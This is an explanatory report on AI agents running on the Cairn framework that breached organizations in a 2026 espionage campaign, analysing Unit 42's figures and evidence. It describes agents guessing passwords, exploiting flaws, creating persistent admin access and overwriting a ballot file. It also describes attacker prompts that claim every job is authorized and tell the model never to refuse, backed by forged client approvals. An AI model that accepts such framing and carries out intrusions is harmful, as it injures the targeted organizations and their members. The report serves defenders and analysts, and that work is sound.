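# AI-run cyberattacks with Cairn on at least 19 organizations, reported in November 2026

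## Who reported the campaign and what the report says

On 12 November 2026 Unit 42, the threat research and incident response team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that Chinese-speaking attackers had used AI agents to attack computer systems. The attackers used Cairn, an open-source framework that lets AI agents work step by step from a starting point to a goal. Unit 42 counted 25 operations against at least 19 organizations in August and September 2026, and found unauthorized access or retrieval of data at 10 of them. These figures appear in the fullest press account, Mirko Zorz's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). Most of the targets worked in semiconductors, defense or civil society. Unit 42 judged with moderate confidence that the attackers were collecting intelligence and had some connection with China,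 which does not by itself mean that the Chinese government directed them. Unit 42 tracks the activity as CL-STA-1238.

Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) was published under the team's name, with no individual authors. Mirko Zorz's article on the trade site Help Net Security is time-stamped two seconds earlier than Unit 42's page, so Palo Alto Networks had evidently briefed the press in advance. David Jones's *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (2026) gave the same totals of 19 and 10 a day later, and EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) repeated them on 15 November. All three articles summarized the same report, so their agreement is not further evidence for the figures. Unit 42 did not name the organizations, as EconoTimes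 noted, so outsiders cannot ask them what happened.

### Testing tools, agents and models

Penetration testing is an authorized attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. A company hires testers, agrees with them which machines they may touch, and receives a list of weaknesses to fix. The testers do much of what a thief would do, such as looking for machines that can be reached from the internet, checking them for outdated software and trying passwords. The customer's permission makes this legal, but a tool that finds an unprotected server for a hired tester will find the same server for anyone else who runs it. If the tool is open source, anyone can download and change it.

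Both attackers and legitimate security testers use Cairn. In October 2026, *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), by a researcher at the security firm NorForge, described a search for Cairn control pages that their owners had left open to the internet. More than 20 looked malicious. A considerable number of others seemed to belong to legitimate testers, and exposed their clients' weaknesses to anyone who found the pages. Cairn's developer describes it as a general-purpose problem-solving engine, according to *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zeljka Zorz, 2026). Cisco Talos, another security research team, has a separate framework, also called CAIRN, for hunting malware that incorporates AI.

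Cairn coordinates AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions, runs them with software tools and uses the results to choose what to do next, whereas an ordinary chatbot returns text and waits for the next question. If an agent tries to log in somewhere and fails, the model reads the error message before it picks the next action. Older attack software could also run unattended, but it mostly worked through a fixed list of checks, and a person had to look at the output and decide what to try next. An agent makes many of those decisions itself, though a human operator still supplies the target and the goal. Andy Piazza, who directs threat research at Unit 42, told Jones that this kind of automation lets attackers "hit more targets faster".

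The agents need a model to make their choices, and the attackers used models from two Chinese developers, Zhipu and DeepSeek. Jones calls these models open-source. A narrower term is "open-weight", which means that a model's trained parameters are published, so anyone with the hardware can run it, whether or not the developer has also released the training data and code. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses that term for one of the models in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the attackers were using it by September at the latest. A developer that sells access to a model through its own servers can watch for abuse and close accounts, but it cannot monitor or cut off someone who runs a private copy of an open-weight model.

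### Ways in

A credential is a password, key or token that proves identity to a system. An attacker with a valid credential does not need to break through the software's defenses, and the intrusion may look like an employee logging in when it appears in the system's records. One way to obtain credentials is to guess them. An AI agent can spend hours trying common passwords against long lists of user names, which a person would find tedious.

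A zero-day is a software flaw exploited before its maintainers know of it or have a fix, so defenders have nothing to install. An older flaw usually has a fix, and the attacker is counting on somebody not having applied it. The difference matters when judging how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities, because finding a new flaw ordinarily takes skill, whereas trying known ones takes mainly time. The campaign that Unit 42 reported relied largely on known flaws, which Mirko Zorz says included weak passwords and old, publicly catalogued bugs. Cairn has also been used to exploit at least one zero-day. In a separate campaign that Amazon investigated, agents running on Cairn found and exploited one in a medical imaging application, as Zeljka Zorz reported on 23 November.

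### What the numbers count

An operation is one task given to Cairn, with a starting point and a goal. An organization may face several, so the number of operations (25) can exceed the number of organizations (19). EconoTimes reported that the researchers could not link every operation to a specific target, so nobody outside the attackers' group can tell from the totals how many operations succeeded. The 10 breached organizations therefore cannot be divided by the 25 operations to get a 40 percent success rate.

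Ten out of 19, a little over half, is a sounder fraction because both numbers count organizations. But the 19 is a minimum, and including any missing targets would raise or lower the fraction. The attackers also chose these organizations, in at least one case after someone had gathered information about the target, so the fraction is a poor guide to an average company's odds. The period is also imprecise. Mirko Zorz dates the operations as a whole to August and September but reports simultaneous attempts against 19 organizations within two weeks, which suggests that the attackers did much of the work in a short burst.

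The word "breached" can blur the difference between being targeted, being accessed and losing data. An organization is a target as soon as the operator points an agent at it, even if the agent fails to get in. Access means the attackers got past a control, for instance by logging in as somebody else or opening a database that should have been closed to them. Losing data means the attackers took a copy of it. Unit 42's figure of 10 covers unauthorized access or retrieval of data, so the number of organizations that lost data may be smaller than 10.

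At a US teachers' union, the attackers' logs document access to more than a million member records. EconoTimes added that Unit 42's findings did not establish that the attackers had copied every record they reached, so the number stolen may be lower. Attackers can also do damage without copying anything. At a standards body, they overwrote a live ballot document.

### Why a security company publishes such a report

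Unit 42 studies attackers and also works for paying customers who have suffered a break-in, and both activities give it material to publish. Such reports warn potential victims and help other researchers compare cases. They are also advertising, since a detailed account of an attack shows customers that the company can detect attacks.

The mixture is easy to see in a July 2026 report by Unit 42 on a different Chinese-speaking attacker who had also used an AI agent. Unit 42 named the Palo Alto Networks products that would protect readers and gave telephone numbers for the incident response team. It also said the company had shared its findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members use one another's intelligence to protect their customers. Competitors in that group therefore got the information too, which would hardly have been necessary if the report were only meant to sell products.

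The November report also appears alongside services for sale. Above its text, Unit 42 lists 13 "Related Products", five of which carry Unit 42's own name, including an AI security assessment and the incident response service. The team that described the threat therefore has services on sale against it. Eighteen months before the Cairn report, Palo Alto Networks announced in *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* (2025) that Unit 42 had built an AI attack system, and argued that agents could make attacks a hundred times faster. The company planned to use the system in its "purple teaming" exercises, in which a customer's defenders practice against simulated attackers.

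Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so it gains when readers believe that AI-run attacks are common and formidable. That is more reason to question the report's emphasis than its counts. The phrase "Autonomous AI" in the title, for example, calls for some caution, because human operators chose the targets and could step in during an operation. According to Mirko Zorz, the company's Unit 42 team also concluded that AI had raised the volume and coverage of the attacks without making them more complex, and that patching and better control of passwords and accounts still work. Palo Alto Networks sells help with some of those measures too, so the conclusion does not go entirely against its interests, but a team bent on frightening people would have had little reason to include it.

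### How Unit 42 obtained the attackers' records

Much of what Unit 42 reported must have come from the attackers' side. The press accounts give the model behind each group of operations, the running times, and the instructions the attackers wrote for the models. A victim's own logs would show incoming connections and perhaps new accounts, but none of these details. Cairn records its activity as it runs, so anyone who obtains its logs has something close to a chronological record of the intrusion.

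The press coverage does not explain how Unit 42 obtained the logs. EconoTimes describes their contents. Mirko Zorz places the attackers' server in Hong Kong and reproduces a picture, supplied by Palo Alto Networks, of the login page of the attackers' Cairn installation. The picture proves that Unit 42 found the server, but it doesn't show how the team was able to read the data behind the login.

Researchers in comparable cases have mostly benefited from an attacker's carelessness. In the July case, according to Unit 42, the attacker's own AI agent started a file server in the wrong directory, which exposed the whole workspace to the internet. Piazza told IT Brew that the team could then read the attacker's configuration files and the instructions sent to the models. Zeljka Zorz reported that Amazon found a Cairn installation that was publicly accessible without a login. Snorre used Shodan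 and Censys, two search engines that index internet-connected machines instead of web pages, to find exposed panels. These are attackers' control pages whose records outsiders can read because the pages were left open. Most control pages for AI tools of this type required a login, but Cairn's were among the most neglected.

Other investigations begin with a victim. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* grew out of a ransomware case, in which an attacker breaks into a network and demands payment. The team learned about the AI tools partly because the attacker talked about them during negotiations. Investigators who start with a victim can see the damage well, but they may have to rely on an attacker who is trying to get paid to learn how the attack was done.

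For CL-STA-1238, the most likely explanation is an exposed panel or an open file server, because Cairn's users have often left their systems exposed. The login page makes an exposed panel somewhat less likely, since a working login would have kept outsiders out. A hosting company or another security firm could also have passed the files on, though nothing in the coverage suggests that either did.

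How Unit 42 obtained the logs determines how complete they are. If Unit 42 read a single server, its count covers only operations that the attackers ran there and had not deleted, and would miss any on a second server. Logs of this type can also contain errors, because the language model labels facts as confirmed and goals as met, and it can be wrong about both. An entry recording a successful login is good evidence that the agent tried to log in, but weaker evidence that it succeeded, unless the researchers also have the system's response or confirmation from the organization.

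## How Cairn works and what its human operators did

Cairn was about four months old when the attackers began using it. Its developer publishes the code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, under the account name oritera. According to *Cairn by oritera*, a listing on the open-source software tracker SourcePulse, the project was one month old in late May 2026 and had 1,212 stars, which GitHub users use to bookmark projects that interest them.

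oritera's *Cairn*, the description published with the code, dates the software's first full run to 4 a.m. on the day of an AI penetration testing challenge organized by Tencent Cloud. The contest drew 610 teams. Cairn was the only entry to solve all 54 problems but finished third, so the scoring must have rewarded something else as well, perhaps speed. ara.so's *cairn-ai-pentest* (2026), a third-party guide to the software, credits a team called Bytex and puts it fourth "online", which may refer to an earlier round.

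The contest score is weak evidence of how well Cairn does against real organizations. Organizers build a solution into each contest problem, but a company's network may have no opening that an agent can find, and the agent cannot know this in advance.

oritera tells users to run Cairn only where they have explicit authorization, and disclaims responsibility for misuse. This condition has no technical force. Cairn's standard instructions even tell the model never to refuse a task, as Mirko Zorz reported.

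### Facts, intents and hints

A penetration tester knows where the work begins and what would count as success, but not how to get from one to the other. oritera treats this as a search problem, and argues that mathematical proof is one too. All the situations the tester could reach form what computer scientists call a state space, in which each action leads from one situation to another. There are far too many to try them all, so Cairn uses a language model to pick out the promising ones.

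Each task in Cairn is a project with a goal and a starting point, called the origin. Several AI agents, which oritera calls workers, read and add to one shared record of the project, the "blackboard". A fact records something an agent has found out, for example that a certain machine is switched on. An intent records something worth trying that no agent has tried yet. A human can add a hint at any time, and the agents take it into account when they next read the blackboard. Snorre found the same elements on the exposed panels of people using Cairn for real attacks, so the description fits the software in use. The panels show the entries, including dead ends, as a graph that grows from the origin toward the goal.

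The agents never send each other messages. They coordinate only through what they leave on the blackboard, a method oritera calls "stigmergy", the biologists' term for the way ants coordinate through the trails they leave. No agent has to remember the whole project, and if one crashes or finishes its work, another can read the blackboard and carry on. Because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, this probably helps explain how some of the attackers' operations could run for days.

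A program called the dispatcher assigns work to the agents and writes the results to the blackboard. It normally gives each project its own container, a sealed-off software environment where several agents can work at once. A later version of the developer's description, *Cairn*, also describes a simpler mode that runs the agents directly on the user's machine, without containers.

Cairn's agents are existing programs, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Cairn does not include a language model, so users enter the address of the one they want. The attackers could therefore use Chinese models without redesigning anything.

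### The loop applied to a broken network

Suppose a student can no longer open a shared folder from a laptop on a small home test network. The origin is the laptop with its error message, and the goal is to find the cause. Cairn begins with a "bootstrap" task, in which one agent tries to solve the whole problem. The agent looks up the file server's name and finds that it points to an address where no machine responds. This does not explain the fault, so the agent posts it as a fact and the project continues.

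An agent then takes on a "reason" task. It reads the whole blackboard, judges that the cause is still unknown, and posts two intents, one to check whether the server is running and one to check whether it has moved to another address. Two agents start "explore" tasks, and each claims one intent to avoid doing the same work. The first agent reports that the server is running. Meanwhile, the student remembers that the router is new since Tuesday and types that in as a hint. The second agent looks at the router, finds that it has given the server a new address, and posts that.

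In the next reason task, an agent puts these entries together and works out the cause, which is that the laptop is still using the server's old address. The agent then marks the project as complete.

Nobody had given Cairn a procedure for repairing shared folders. The model supplied the knowledge of networks, while the framework kept the record and set the order of work. An attacker can start the same loop by specifying someone else's network as the origin and access to it as the goal.

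The student's project ended because an agent judged that it had met the goal. It could also have ended if the agents had run out of things to try or the student had stopped it. According to Mirko Zorz, the attackers' operations could end in the same three ways.

Errors can get into Cairn's logs because the model judges its own work in this loop. oritera defines a fact as a confirmed, objective finding, but none of Cairn's three task types is specifically for checking facts. If the second agent had misread the router's settings, later agents would have treated the mistake as established until one of them happened to contradict it or the student noticed. The model can also misjudge whether it has met a goal. In a contest, the organizers can decide whether an answer is right, but an attacker who asks for "access" leaves the model to decide what counts as access.

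### Why a general tool is less predictable

Tools made specifically for penetration testing usually divide up the work in advance. Help Net Security's *BlacksmithAI* describes a tool in which a coordinating agent directs five others: one gathers information, one looks for running services, one evaluates weaknesses, one tries to exploit them and one examines how far the intrusion could spread. OODA Loop's *PentAGI* describes a tool with a coordinator and three specialists, one of which does research. In Cairn, by contrast, any agent can do any task, and the tasks depend on what the blackboard contains at that moment.

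Eyal Sela, who directs threat intelligence at Gambit Security, told Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, that Cairn "has no internal structuring for cybersecurity". He thinks this makes it more significant than Artex, an AI attack tool that an FBI advisory covered in November 2026, because a more generic tool has less structure around how it solves a task and is therefore less predictable.

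A defender who has watched a few attacks by a tool with fixed stages knows roughly what comes after the first scan and can look out for it. With Cairn, an early discovery can change everything the agents do afterward, so two runs against the same network may have little in common.

This is a difference of degree, because dedicated tools also run on language models and vary in their behavior. Sela was giving an expert's judgment and did not cite a measurement. The unpredictability is mainly in which actions the agents choose and in what order. Each action, such as guessing a password, works the same way whenever the agents try it, so a defender who has closed a weakness doesn't need to know when they will try to exploit it.

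### What the attackers changed

The attackers ran a modified copy, or fork, of Cairn on their Hong Kong server. Mirko Zorz reported that it included an exploitation skill pack called "AIScan Runner Skills", which the public project lacks. In AI agents, a skill is usually a set of written instructions, often with small programs attached, that an agent can load for a particular type of job. The attackers also added a text in Chinese in which they told the model that every job was authorized security testing.

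The skill pack restored some of the specialization that Cairn's developer had left out. oritera stresses that the system entered its contest with no tuning and no tools made for the field. The attackers evidently expected such help to improve their results. Sela's point about unpredictability may therefore apply less to the attackers' copy than to the public version, since an agent with ready-made instructions for a common weakness is likely to exploit it in much the same way each time.

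How much the pack helped is unclear. Measuring that would require running the same tasks with and without it, which the attackers had no particular reason to do. The changes do show that the attackers did more than download and run a free program. Somebody had to write or obtain the skills, fit them into Cairn and set up the server, perhaps with the help of an AI coding tool. This human work doesn't require rare expertise, but the operations' running times don't include it.

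### What people did and what the agents did

EconoTimes reported that the operators chose the targets and goals and could step in while an operation was running. They often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. The model then reviewed what it had confirmed, picked the next action and ran it, and the framework logged the result.

The operators contributed more than the amount they typed suggests, because they chose the targets. Entering a domain name takes seconds, but it determines which organization the agents spend the next day attacking. Unit 42 judged that the campaign was intelligence collection partly because of which targets the operators chose.

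One task came with much more preparation. The operator gave Cairn the addresses of a semiconductor equipment supplier's VPN (virtual private network) gateways, which employees use to reach internal systems from outside, along with group names and shared group passwords for several sites. Mirko Zorz concluded that someone had gathered these details beforehand. That could have been the operator, a colleague or a seller of stolen credentials, and an earlier automated search may have found some of them. Otherwise, the agents would have had to find the details themselves, and they might not have been able to.

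People apparently also made decisions between operations. When an attack using one DeepSeek model failed, the attackers seem to have tried the same target again with another, which suggests that somebody was reading the results and choosing which failed attacks to retry.

Individual operations lasted from about 20 minutes to more than 50 hours, which a human team could sustain only by working in shifts. Long operations did not always succeed. Greig reported that in a university case Amazon investigated, the agents spent 16 hours on an attempt that failed. A 20-minute operation may have succeeded quickly, or the operator may have stopped it.

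The two extremes also reveal little about how long a typical operation took. The total for all 25 would be 58 hours if 24 had taken 20 minutes each and one had taken 50 hours, but about 1,200 hours if 24 had taken 50 hours each and one had taken 20 minutes. The true total could be almost anywhere between these figures, or somewhat above them, so nobody can work out from the range how much labor the agents saved.

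### How far the word "autonomous" fits

Unit 42 put "Autonomous AI" in the report's title and wrote in its one-line summary that attackers used Cairn "to autonomously breach" their targets. Whether this is accurate depends on which decisions "autonomous" covers.

The word fits if it refers to choosing the next action. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, said the agents in the university case planned and adjusted their approach "without the operator choosing each next step", according to Greig. Cairn is designed to work this way.

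In the campaign that Unit 42 reported, the operators chose whom to attack and why, so the word does not fit if it covers those choices. The word also does not rule out human help during an attack. Even in Amazon's case, Zeljka Zorz reported, the operator stepped in for one session and directed the agents to other machines.

Unit 42 has also used "autonomous" for a different division of labor. In July 2026 it described an "autonomous hacking campaign" by another Chinese-speaking attacker, whose AI agent looked for targets, found tools and started attacks without human intervention. However, the confirmed damage in that case came from the attacker's manual work. In the Cairn campaign, people picked the targets and agents did most of the work of breaking in. The Cairn agents had less freedom to choose than the July agent but apparently achieved more. Using the same label for both campaigns hides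 whether the AI can break in without a skilled person at the keyboard, which is the difference that matters most to a potential victim.

Anthropic, the American AI company, estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work in an espionage campaign it reported in 2025, with humans intervening at four to six critical decision points for each target, according to HSToday's *Chinese State Hackers Weaponized AI to Launch Dozens of Autonomous Cyberattacks*. The percentage is hard to interpret. At its busiest, the AI in that campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second, so any count of actions will give the AI a large share, because a failed login would count as much as the decision to attack a particular ministry.

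The number of human decisions per target is more informative. In many of the Cairn operations, the operators may have made only two, choosing the target and the goal, if they then left the agents alone. It is unclear how often they stepped in. Cairn records hints on the blackboard along with everything else, so a researcher with complete logs could count the hints in each operation and check whether the successful ones had received more. A count of zero would be strong evidence that the agents had worked alone, though an operator who stopped a project and restarted it with better instructions would leave no hint.

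The operators also chose to control the targets themselves, which the software did not require. Snorre described a group of criminals who had more than 1,100 attack projects on 14 exposed panels and appear to have automated much of the work of giving tasks to Cairn. One typical task included a list of online shops in four countries and a statement that software had already checked that they accepted orders. People had still chosen to target online shops, but they probably did not type in each one. The same arrangement would presumably work for defense contractors, although a list of worthwhile espionage targets is shorter and takes more judgment to draw up.

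In the campaign Unit 42 reported, people started each attack for their own reasons, and agents carried it out. "Autonomous" is therefore a fair description of the operations once they were under way, but it is misleading when applied to the whole campaign.

### Why one person could have been enough

Unit 42 believes that one operator or a small team ran the whole campaign. The attackers made simultaneous attempts against 19 organizations within two weeks, which investigators would once have taken as a sign of many people at work. As Mirko Zorz put it, operator hours used to limit how many targets an attacker could work on at once.

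That cap was tight. A person who works ten hours a day for two weeks has 140 hours, or a little over seven for each of 19 organizations. That is plenty of time to enter a domain name and a goal, check the blackboard occasionally and read what the agents found, but not much to study an unfamiliar network, try one approach after another and keep track of the results, especially while doing the same for 18 other organizations.

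Cairn's design makes it easy to run several attacks at once. Each project has its own blackboard, and normally its own container, so the operator can start a second project without disturbing the first. A stalled project uses computing time but hardly any of the operator's time. According to EconoTimes, this automated coordination could have allowed a small group to pursue more targets simultaneously.

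Software also did work that would once have occupied several people in a ransomware case that Unit 42 described in September 2026. One attacker's agents had about as much impact as several red teams, groups of professionals who play the attacker in security exercises, working together. Unit 42 estimated that this would normally take people about two weeks. The two cases do not show the same saving, because the ransomware attacker thoroughly attacked a single company, whereas many of the Cairn operations may have gone no further than one badly protected system.

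This evidence shows that a small team would have been enough, but it doesn't establish that the team was small. Five people could share one Cairn installation, and if they used the same account, the logs might look much as they would for one person. A single modified copy of Cairn on a single server fits a small group, since separate teams would be more likely to have separate setups, but it fits one unit of a large organization equally well. EconoTimes reports Unit 42's view as a probability, which seems right.

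The estimate also covers only the people who ran the operations. Others may have supplied the VPN details or written the skill pack, and somebody presumably had to go through the data the agents took. That data included more than a million member records from one organization, so reviewing it could have been more work than launching the attacks, unless the attackers also used a language model for this.

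## What the attackers' logs record about targets and breaches

### The sectors

According to Mirko Zorz, the attackers' targets included seven organizations in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, four in human rights or civil society, and three in defense or defense policy. The seven supply-chain organizations presumably include the equipment supplier whose VPN details the operator had in advance.

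At least five of the 19 organizations fall outside these groups. Neither Mirko Zorz nor EconoTimes identifies their sectors, and Unit 42 mentions only the same three sectors in its title and summary. Two known victims, a standards body and a teachers' union, could be among these organizations. But Unit 42 may have counted either one among the 14, since many definitions of civil society include unions and an industry standards body could belong to the semiconductor supply chain. Depending on where these two belong, the sector is unknown for three to five of the 19.

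Unit 42 based its judgment that the attackers were collecting intelligence partly on their choice of targets. If the missing organizations turned out to be hotels and online shops, that choice would look less deliberate.

The number of American targets is also unclear. Jones describes the campaign as aimed at key US sectors, but Mirko Zorz expressly places only one victim, the teachers' union, in the United States. Some of the seven chip supply chain companies could easily be in other countries, since those supply chains cross many borders.

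There is no breakdown of the 10 breached organizations by sector. The press accounts describe four breaches, at the standards body, the union, a semiconductor company and a defense-policy program. None of the four is a human rights group. The attackers may have failed against all of the human rights groups they targeted, or the press may have left out such breaches because the details were less striking or more sensitive.

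### The standards body

Companies use standards bodies to agree on technical rules, such as the shape of a connector. The attackers got into this one in several ways. The first that Mirko Zorz lists is password spraying, or trying a few common passwords against many accounts. It produced dozens of valid credentials.

The attackers also found a cloud storage location that anyone could change without logging in. They used it to overwrite the document for a ballot that was still open. Members who opened the file after that could have read something other than the text they were supposed to vote on.

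It is unclear why the attackers replaced the document. Spies usually try to avoid being noticed, and replacing a document that voters are reading is likely to attract attention. An agent may have been testing whether the storage would accept a change and used a real file, whereas a careful human tester would have created a new, harmless one. The attackers may also have tampered with the document deliberately. The content of the replacement would probably show which explanation is right, but the press accounts do not describe it.

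Other flaws let the attackers log in as any customer and control meeting and voting functions. There is no report that they cast or changed a vote, but the standards body would still have had to check its own records to be sure that recent ballot results were genuine. The breach could therefore have been expensive even if the attackers took nothing.

### The teachers' union

The weakness at the union was in its process for creating accounts. When someone logs in to a website, the site opens a session, which lets them move between pages without typing the password again. Attackers could make the union's system open valid sessions for people who had never proved their identity. Security researchers call this an authentication bypass, because the attacker skips the identity check and doesn't need a stolen password.

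Mirko Zorz quotes Unit 42 as saying that the framework "logged access" to more than one million member records, roughly 31,000 contacts from a customer relationship management system, and the staff's password hashes.

A hash is a scrambled version of a password. A well-run system stores only the hash, and at each login it scrambles the typed password and checks for a match. Nobody can directly unscramble a hash, but attackers who have a copy can test guesses on their own computer, where no system counts the failures. This may reveal a short or common password but probably not a long, random one. The attackers could therefore have worked out staff passwords from the hashes weeks later, and Cairn's logs would not record it if they did the guessing with other software.

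The million records may cover fewer than a million current members, because membership databases often keep former members and contain duplicates. The harm the access could do also depends on what the records contain, and Jones says only that they held personal data. A list of names and union branches would be much less useful to a criminal than one with dates of birth and home addresses.

### The semiconductor company and the defense-policy program

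The agents obtained a password at the semiconductor company by brute force, which means trying many passwords until one works. This method often fails. Greig reported that in the university case Amazon investigated, Cairn's agents tested more than 30,000 combinations of names and passwords over more than six hours. They had 80 real user names, so they tried an average of about 375 passwords for each, and none worked. The agents at the semiconductor company may have been no more skillful, and may just have encountered a weaker password or a system that did not block repeated failures.

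The password belonged to a production system, one in live use rather than a test copy. Once inside, the attackers created new administrator accounts and a persistent API token. An API (application programming interface) lets other programs request data or actions from a system. A token identifies the program making the request, and a persistent one works for a long time or until somebody cancels it. If the company had changed only the guessed password, the attackers could have come back through the new accounts or with the token.

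The press did not report that the attackers took any data from this company, so Unit 42 may have counted it for unauthorized access alone. It could still be the most serious of the four breaches, because an attacker with an administrator account can keep returning to read new data, while a copied membership list starts to go out of date immediately.

The breach at the defense-policy program was much smaller. Mirko Zorz reports that an open registration endpoint, the server address that handles new accounts, exposed about 500 user records. Some had email addresses ending in .mil or .gov, which are reserved for the US military and US government bodies. The attackers may not have had to log in.

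The 500 records are about one two-thousandth of the number at the union, but they may have been more useful to a spy. They link particular officials to a particular program, which would help someone write those officials a convincing fraudulent email. The union accounts for more than 99.9 percent of the records counted in press reports, so the total is a poor guide to what an intelligence service would have gained.

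These four of the 10 breaches range from lasting administrator access at a chip company to a sign-up page that gave out too much. The other six could fall anywhere in that range, but they were probably less serious on average, because companies and journalists tend to describe the most striking cases.

### Familiar kinds of flaw

Mirko Zorz gives a longer list of the weaknesses that the attackers exploited across the campaign. It includes authentication bypasses, weak passwords, and default credentials, which are the user names and passwords that come with a product and that the buyer is supposed to change. The list also includes cloud APIs that should not have been reachable from the internet, and old flaws listed in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog that gives each reported flaw a standard number.

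An insecure direct object reference, one of the flaws on the list, means that a system checks that a user has logged in but not whether that user is allowed to see the record requested, so it can show one user another's file. Mass assignment, also on the list, means that a program saves everything a user submits, including details that only an administrator should be able to set, so an ordinary account can gain an administrator's powers. Mirko Zorz does not connect either flaw with a particular victim, so they may have played a part in the six undescribed breaches or be among the flaws he mentions but does not name at the standards body.

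All of these are old and well understood, which supports Unit 42's view that AI increased the volume of the attacks and not their complexity. But a flaw of a familiar kind may still be missing from the CVE catalog, which lists bugs in specific versions of common products and doesn't normally cover mistakes in a website that one organization built for itself. If the union's account system was custom-built, the agents had to discover the bypass by trying things and reading the responses, and the union had no ready-made fix to install.

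An unknown flaw in a single organization's website technically fits the definition of a zero-day, but researchers usually reserve the term for flaws in software that many organizations use, because attackers can use one such flaw against many targets. The union's flaw would have been useful only against the union, unless it was in a product that other organizations had also bought. Finding it would still have taken some work, so calling such a flaw an "old bug" understates what the agents did.

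### What the numbers 25, 19 and 10 allow

Unit 42 found breaches at 10 of at least 19 targeted organizations, or at most 53 percent. If the attackers targeted 21 organizations, the same 10 would be 48 percent. The 53 percent limit applies only to breaches that Unit 42 found. If the team missed one target that was also breached, the true figure would be 11 of 20, or 55 percent.

If each of the 25 operations targeted a single organization, the attackers targeted at most 25 organizations, and the 10 known to have been breached were at least 40 percent of them. The true maximum is probably lower, because the attackers appear to have retried targets with a second DeepSeek model after another had failed to breach them. If all four operations with the second model were retries, there were at most 21 organizations.

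Between 40 and 64 percent of the 25 operations succeeded, if each had one target and Unit 42 identified the breached organizations correctly. Nobody can count the successes directly, but each of the 10 breached organizations must have faced at least one successful operation, so at least 10 succeeded. Each of the other nine organizations must have faced at least one failed operation, so at most 16 succeeded.

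That range depends on assumptions that may not hold. An operation aimed at a company that runs websites for several customers could have breached more than one organization. Two operations could also have shared a success, for example if one found a password and the next one used it. "Success" here means the attackers got some access or data, possibly far less than the operator had asked for.

These percentages don't measure how much better the AI was than a human attacker would have been. That would require knowing how a person would have done in the same two weeks against the same organizations, some of which had very weak defenses.

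### Two months or two weeks

Mirko Zorz doesn't give exact dates for the two weeks in which the attackers targeted all 19 organizations, but they could fit into August and September in two simple ways.

The two weeks could have been the whole campaign, running from late August into early September, with "August and September" as a loose date. The operations could also have been spread over both months, with a busy period in the middle. EconoTimes wrote that they ran "from August through September", which fits the second reading a little better, although a journalist could have expanded "August and September" into that phrase.

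On the second reading, most of the work outside the busy period was probably tests and repeat attempts. The attackers targeted all 19 identified organizations within the two weeks, so any earlier or later operation must have targeted one of those organizations or something Unit 42 could not identify.

All 25 operations could have fit into two weeks. Even if each had lasted 50 hours, the total would have been 1,250 hours. Two weeks contain 336 hours, so an average of fewer than four operations would have had to run at once. Most were probably shorter. The running times are therefore consistent with either reading, and only the dates in the logs could show which is correct.

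### How far an agent's log can be trusted

An agent's log contains the language model's own judgments, which can be wrong. It also records what the software did and what came back, such as a request to a server and the server's reply, and this record is hard to get wrong by accident.

A single sentence in the logs can contain both recorded results and the model's judgments. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, an account by a security center at the University of Texas at Austin, quotes from the log of the agent in the July campaign. The agent wrote about one product, "Deployments small (84 alive), exploitable probably 0." The 84 was presumably a count of systems that were online, while the zero was a guess, and copying both into a table would make them look equally reliable.

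Errors of this type have affected real attacks. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, wrote that "hallucinatory flaws" limited the AI's autonomy in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. A language model hallucinates when it presents false statements as fact. AI CERTs was summarizing other people's findings, so its account is weak evidence for how often this happened, but hallucination is well known from ordinary uses of language models.

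Some false statements in the Cairn files were deliberate. According to Mirko Zorz, each operation generated a file declaring that the client had approved the work, though no client had. Anyone who read that file without knowing the background might have mistaken the campaign for legitimate penetration testing.

Cairn's logs also record failures. In Amazon's case they showed the 148 actions of the failed 16-hour attempt and the unsuccessful password guessing, and Greig reported that the agents succeeded only once in finding a way in. A log with many failed attempts is more believable when it records a success than one in which every attack succeeded, though it can still be wrong about a particular case.

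Amazon also checked its most important log entry, the zero-day in the medical imaging application, with the application's maintainers. They confirmed the flaw by publishing an advisory and working on a fix, though the agents may have been wrong about other things.

The breach of the second university in that case was less certain. Greig wrote that the attacker used the same flaw to breach it, but Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* (2026), an entry in a collection of AI incidents, says that Amazon inferred this. The inference may well be right, but a reader of only Greig's news article would not know that one breach was better documented than the other.

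The same thing may have happened in the coverage of Unit 42's findings. Mirko Zorz and EconoTimes both attribute the numbers for the union to Cairn's logs. For the semiconductor company, EconoTimes writes that Unit 42 found the unauthorized accounts and the token on the company's system, as though the researchers had seen them there. Unit 42 may have had better evidence for that breach, perhaps from the company itself, or everything may have come from the same logs and only the wording varied.

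### Access and copying

Even an accurate log entry about access doesn't show how much the attackers copied. A database often displays the number of records that match a search before it displays any of them, so an agent could have learned that a million records were available after opening only a few. An entry recording access to a million records would still be accurate at that point.

A single 50-hour operation would have been long enough for the agents to copy a million records. They would have had to read between five and six records a second, which no person could do by hand but a simple program could do easily. Many systems also deliver records in batches of hundreds.

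The attackers may also have copied data without Cairn. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reported that humans made the final decisions about how much data to take and keep in the 2025 campaign. If the Cairn operators worked similarly, they could have let the agents find the records and then used the new accounts or sessions to download them with other software. Cairn would not be expected to log those downloads, so their absence from the logs would be weak evidence that the data was safe.

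The victims' network traffic records would be much better evidence, because a system that measures outgoing data would show a large transfer if someone copied out a million records. Only the organizations or their hosting companies would have those measurements, and they may not have kept them.

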